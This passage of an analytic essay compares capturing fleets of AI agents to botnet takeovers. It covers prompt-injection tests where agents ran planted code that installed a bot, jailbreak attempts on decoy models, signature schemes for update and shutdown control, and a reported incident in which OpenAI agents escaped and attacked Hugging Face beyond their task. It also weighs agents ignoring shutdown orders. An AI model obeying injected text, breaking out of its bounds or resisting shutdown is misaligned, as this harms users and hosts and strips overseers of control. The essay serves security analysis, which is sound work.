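The outsider captures the agent first and then its host. The agent follows the planted instructions and runs code that can install an ordinary bot, which stays on the machine after the agent has finished its task. The user can still give the agent orders, so the outsider has gained command of the agent without isolating it from its user. The experiments did not go as far as building a botnet.

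These results support the third premise, but with less certainty than an ordinary software flaw would. An exploit for a Windows flaw normally works on every computer with the same version and settings, but an AI agent may obey a text once and ignore it the next time. Cursor CLI downloaded the planted material in 17 trials but ran the code in only six. The result also depends on the model. OpenClaw ran the code four times out of ten with one model and every time with another.

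A captor can make up for a low success rate by trying again. If an agent obeys 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%.

However, attempts on the same agent are probably not independent, and each failure gives the owner a chance to notice. The rates are also uncertain, because four successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, so some of the products may have improved since.

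The three cases from 2026 thus differ in what an outsider captured or could have captured:

| Case | The agent | Its account | Its host |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSquatting tests | Obeyed the outsider | Not the target | Ran the outsider's code |
| Symantec's decoy | Belonged to the attackers | Attackers sought keys to other people's paid models | Attackers sought open model servers |
| Moltbook | Out of direct reach | Open to impersonation | Out of reach |

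In these cases, nobody took a working fleet of AI agents from its operator the way police took Emotet. The evidence shows that the parts of such a capture are possible, but nobody has publicly combined them.

### Three imagined fleets

How easily an outsider could capture a fleet depends a good deal on how its owner updates it. Three hypothetical fleets, each with 10,000 AI agents, can illustrate this. Each agent has its own machine with a model stored on it, so no fleet depends on an outside model. An update can change an agent's program or stop the agent, and the fleets differ only in which updates their agents accept.

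The one-key fleet accepts any update signed with a single secret key. Its owner can repair a flaw or stop all 10,000 agents within hours. A thief who copies the key and takes over the update server can do the same, and can also lock the owner out by giving the agents a new key. If the owner loses the only copy of the key, nobody can update the fleet again.

The five-key fleet has five keys, held by five people, and accepts an update only if at least three of them have signed it. Suppose each key has a 10% chance of being stolen over the fleet's lifetime, and the thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

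10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%,

compared with 10% for the one-key fleet. The same calculation applies to accidents. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing a key, the owner has a 0.9% chance of losing three and being locked out. Requiring all five signatures would make theft almost impossible, but the owner would then be locked out by the loss of any one key, which has a 41% chance of happening.

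The advantage would be smaller if the thefts were not independent. One intruder could get all five keys if the holders work in the same office and use the same software. A court could also order three of them to sign. Updates are slower because three people have to approve each one. An owner who sends updates as often as Emotet's operators did would be tempted to let one server hold three keys and sign automatically, which would remove the protection.

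Adding keys does not stop an outsider who seizes the update server from isolating the agents by blocking the owner's updates. The agents would then keep running their old program, with its flaws. To avoid this, the owner could make them stop after a week without a signed message, but then anyone who blocked the server for a week could shut down the whole fleet.

The sealed fleet accepts no updates and has no keys to steal or channel to cut, so an outsider can't isolate it or send it a false update. But the owner can't repair or stop it either. If someone finds a text that reliably makes these agents obey, or a flaw that gives access to their machines, it will keep working for as long as they run. CrowdStrike saw a similar problem in Sality, whose old infected files nobody could update.

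| Event | One-key fleet | Five-key fleet | Sealed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider seizes the update server | Agents run on without updates | Agents run on without updates | No such server |
| An outsider also steals one key | Outsider commands all 10,000 agents | Outsider still can't command them | No keys |
| The owner loses one key | No more updates | Four keys remain | No keys |
| Someone finds a serious flaw | Owner repairs it within hours | Owner repairs it once three people sign | Flaw stays |
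| The owner wants to stop the fleet | One signature | Three signatures | 10,000 separate visits |

The argument from botnets fits the one-key fleet well. It is right that the five-key fleet can be isolated, but it exaggerates the risk that a captor could take command of it. The argument fits the sealed fleet worst, because shared flaws are the only way left to capture the agents, and a captor would have to exploit them one agent at a time unless all the agents read the same source.

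### When signatures weaken

The one-key and five-key fleets are safe only as long as nobody can forge a signature. RSA, the method Conficker used, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into primes, and longer keys are harder to factor. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures. Kovacs adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more are still secure.

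In September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a forgery method that was practical against 1,024-bit keys. The method also lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Conficker used a 4,096-bit key and Sality's newer network used a 2,048-bit key, so neither result is likely to let anyone command those bots. A botnet or fleet of agents still using 1,024-bit keys would be in more danger.

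Newer methods can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in everyday use. According to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026), US agencies said in December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate and widespread threat.

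Having five keys doesn't help if all five use the same signature method, because someone who can forge one signature can forge three. The owner can switch to a stronger method with an ordinary update, but only before forgery becomes practical. After that, a forger could send a competing update first. Operators may well put off the switch. For example, Sality's keys did not change between 2011 and 2026.

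### Agents that act alone, and agents that judge

Cutting the command channel doesn't stop an agent that needs no orders. Such programs are much older than AI agents. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins (writing as MalwareTech, 2026) gives the examples of the Morris worm of 1988 and WannaCry, which spread without an operator in 2017 and locked people's files for ransom. Before doing any damage, WannaCry looked up a domain name that nobody owned. Hutchins registered the name, and the worm stopped. An agent without a command channel may still have another dependency that an outsider can use.

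The agent that Symantec described could work for up to 100,000 steps without asking its operators anything, but it needed a model at every step. An agent can therefore act without orders and still be easy to isolate. An agent that has its own model, its own machine and a task that never ends is harder to stop, because unless it has a flaw, someone has to reach the machine.

An AI agent might also refuse a captor's order. A bot that receives a correctly signed order to delete itself does so, but an AI agent could notice that the order makes no sense for its task, or that it arrived just after a police raid, and ignore it. Stealing the key would then not be enough for command capture. The botnet cases don't test this, because none of the bots could judge an order.

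Because agents can judge, strangers can also try to gain access by persuading them. Markovic describes how the attackers in the Symantec case tried to talk models into helping them. One part of their text presented stealing passwords as ordinary programming work. Another cast the model as a companion devoted to the operator, who would see any refusal as a betrayal. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, quotes a visitor who told a decoy that all its safety rules were permanently off.

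Both recipients were decoys, so these attempts show what attackers try but not how often they succeed. The HalluSquatting tests are better evidence because they used real products, and all nine obeyed planted text at least some of the time. Refusal would also create a problem for the rightful owner, because an agent that ignores suspicious shutdown orders might ignore a genuine one. But an owner who trains it to obey every shutdown order helps a captor who has the key.

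### A sample that favours captors

Even for ordinary software, captured botnets are a biased sample. Police and companies announce their successes, and nobody knows how many attempts failed without publicity. The botnets also ran on hijacked computers, so registrars, hosting companies and courts mostly sided with the captors, and the operators could hardly sue to get their servers back.

A company with a lawful fleet of AI agents would have most of these institutions on its side. If a criminal diverted its domain name, the registrar would help restore it. The company could also go to its own machines and reinstall the software, which no botnet operator could do. So it would probably be harder for a criminal to take and keep such a fleet than it was for captors to take Torpig or Qakbot.

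A government can act against a lawful company's agents without hacking, because the company has an address and a court can order it to stop the agents or sign an update. Lawful fleets are therefore harder for criminals to capture than botnets were, but easier for the state. The botnet record is the best guide to a fleet that runs on other people's machines without permission, whether a criminal started it or the agents spread by themselves.

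### The dispute over an AI-run botnet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The warning was based on an incident that summer. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have been catastrophic.

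Sabin (2026) collected reactions from security specialists in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Rahul Madduluri of the company Doppel thought persistent swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to break into only a few widely used software providers. The Emotet takeover partly supports this, since it also worked through a few update servers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause serious disruption.

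Others doubted the warning or found it too vague to assess. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Johnson reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would break in, persist or escape the police. Sabin also notes that OpenAI's agents got out during a hacking test with their safety filters switched off. Amodei responds to that kind of objection by saying that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

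Nine days before the essay appeared, Hutchins argued more generally against alarm, on the grounds that attacks have been automated for decades and known defences stop even the fastest of them without any AI. That is a good answer to companies selling AI defences, but it is less reassuring about household devices, which botnets still capture in their millions because nobody applies the known defences to them.

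Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, raised the objection most relevant to capture. A traditional botnet costs almost nothing to run once it has infected its machines, but a swarm of AI agents constantly needs models and computing power. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, the provider can watch them and cut them off. If they use a freely available model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

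Cutting off an agent's access to its model or its computing may not always work. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that malicious users had in several cases switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The agent in Symantec's report was meant to make strangers pay for its computing. If that works, no single company can cut the agents off, and thousands of owners of exposed servers would each have to close their own.

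It is unclear how much computing power attackers could steal in this way. Lenhard's 14 decoy servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, but only about 6% of those addresses were used to request output from a model. Most were used only to check which models were available. Many people are therefore looking for open models, and they would have to share what they find, as Mirai's operators had to share cameras. A swarm that needs powerful machines would also have far fewer targets than Mirai had.

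The botnet record supports the word "persistent" in Amodei's warning better than the word "entire". Sality lasted 23 years, and Conficker's infections survived every cleanup attempt. But even the largest of these botnets held only millions of machines, a small part of the internet. No operator kept rivals and police away from all of them. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would also face a much greater effort to stop it than police ever made against Sality.

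Lee's leash does more to limit how long a swarm can run than how much harm the swarm does before someone cuts it off. OpenAI's agents were probably on the shortest possible leash, because the company controlled both the model and the computers it ran on, but they still attacked Hugging Face.
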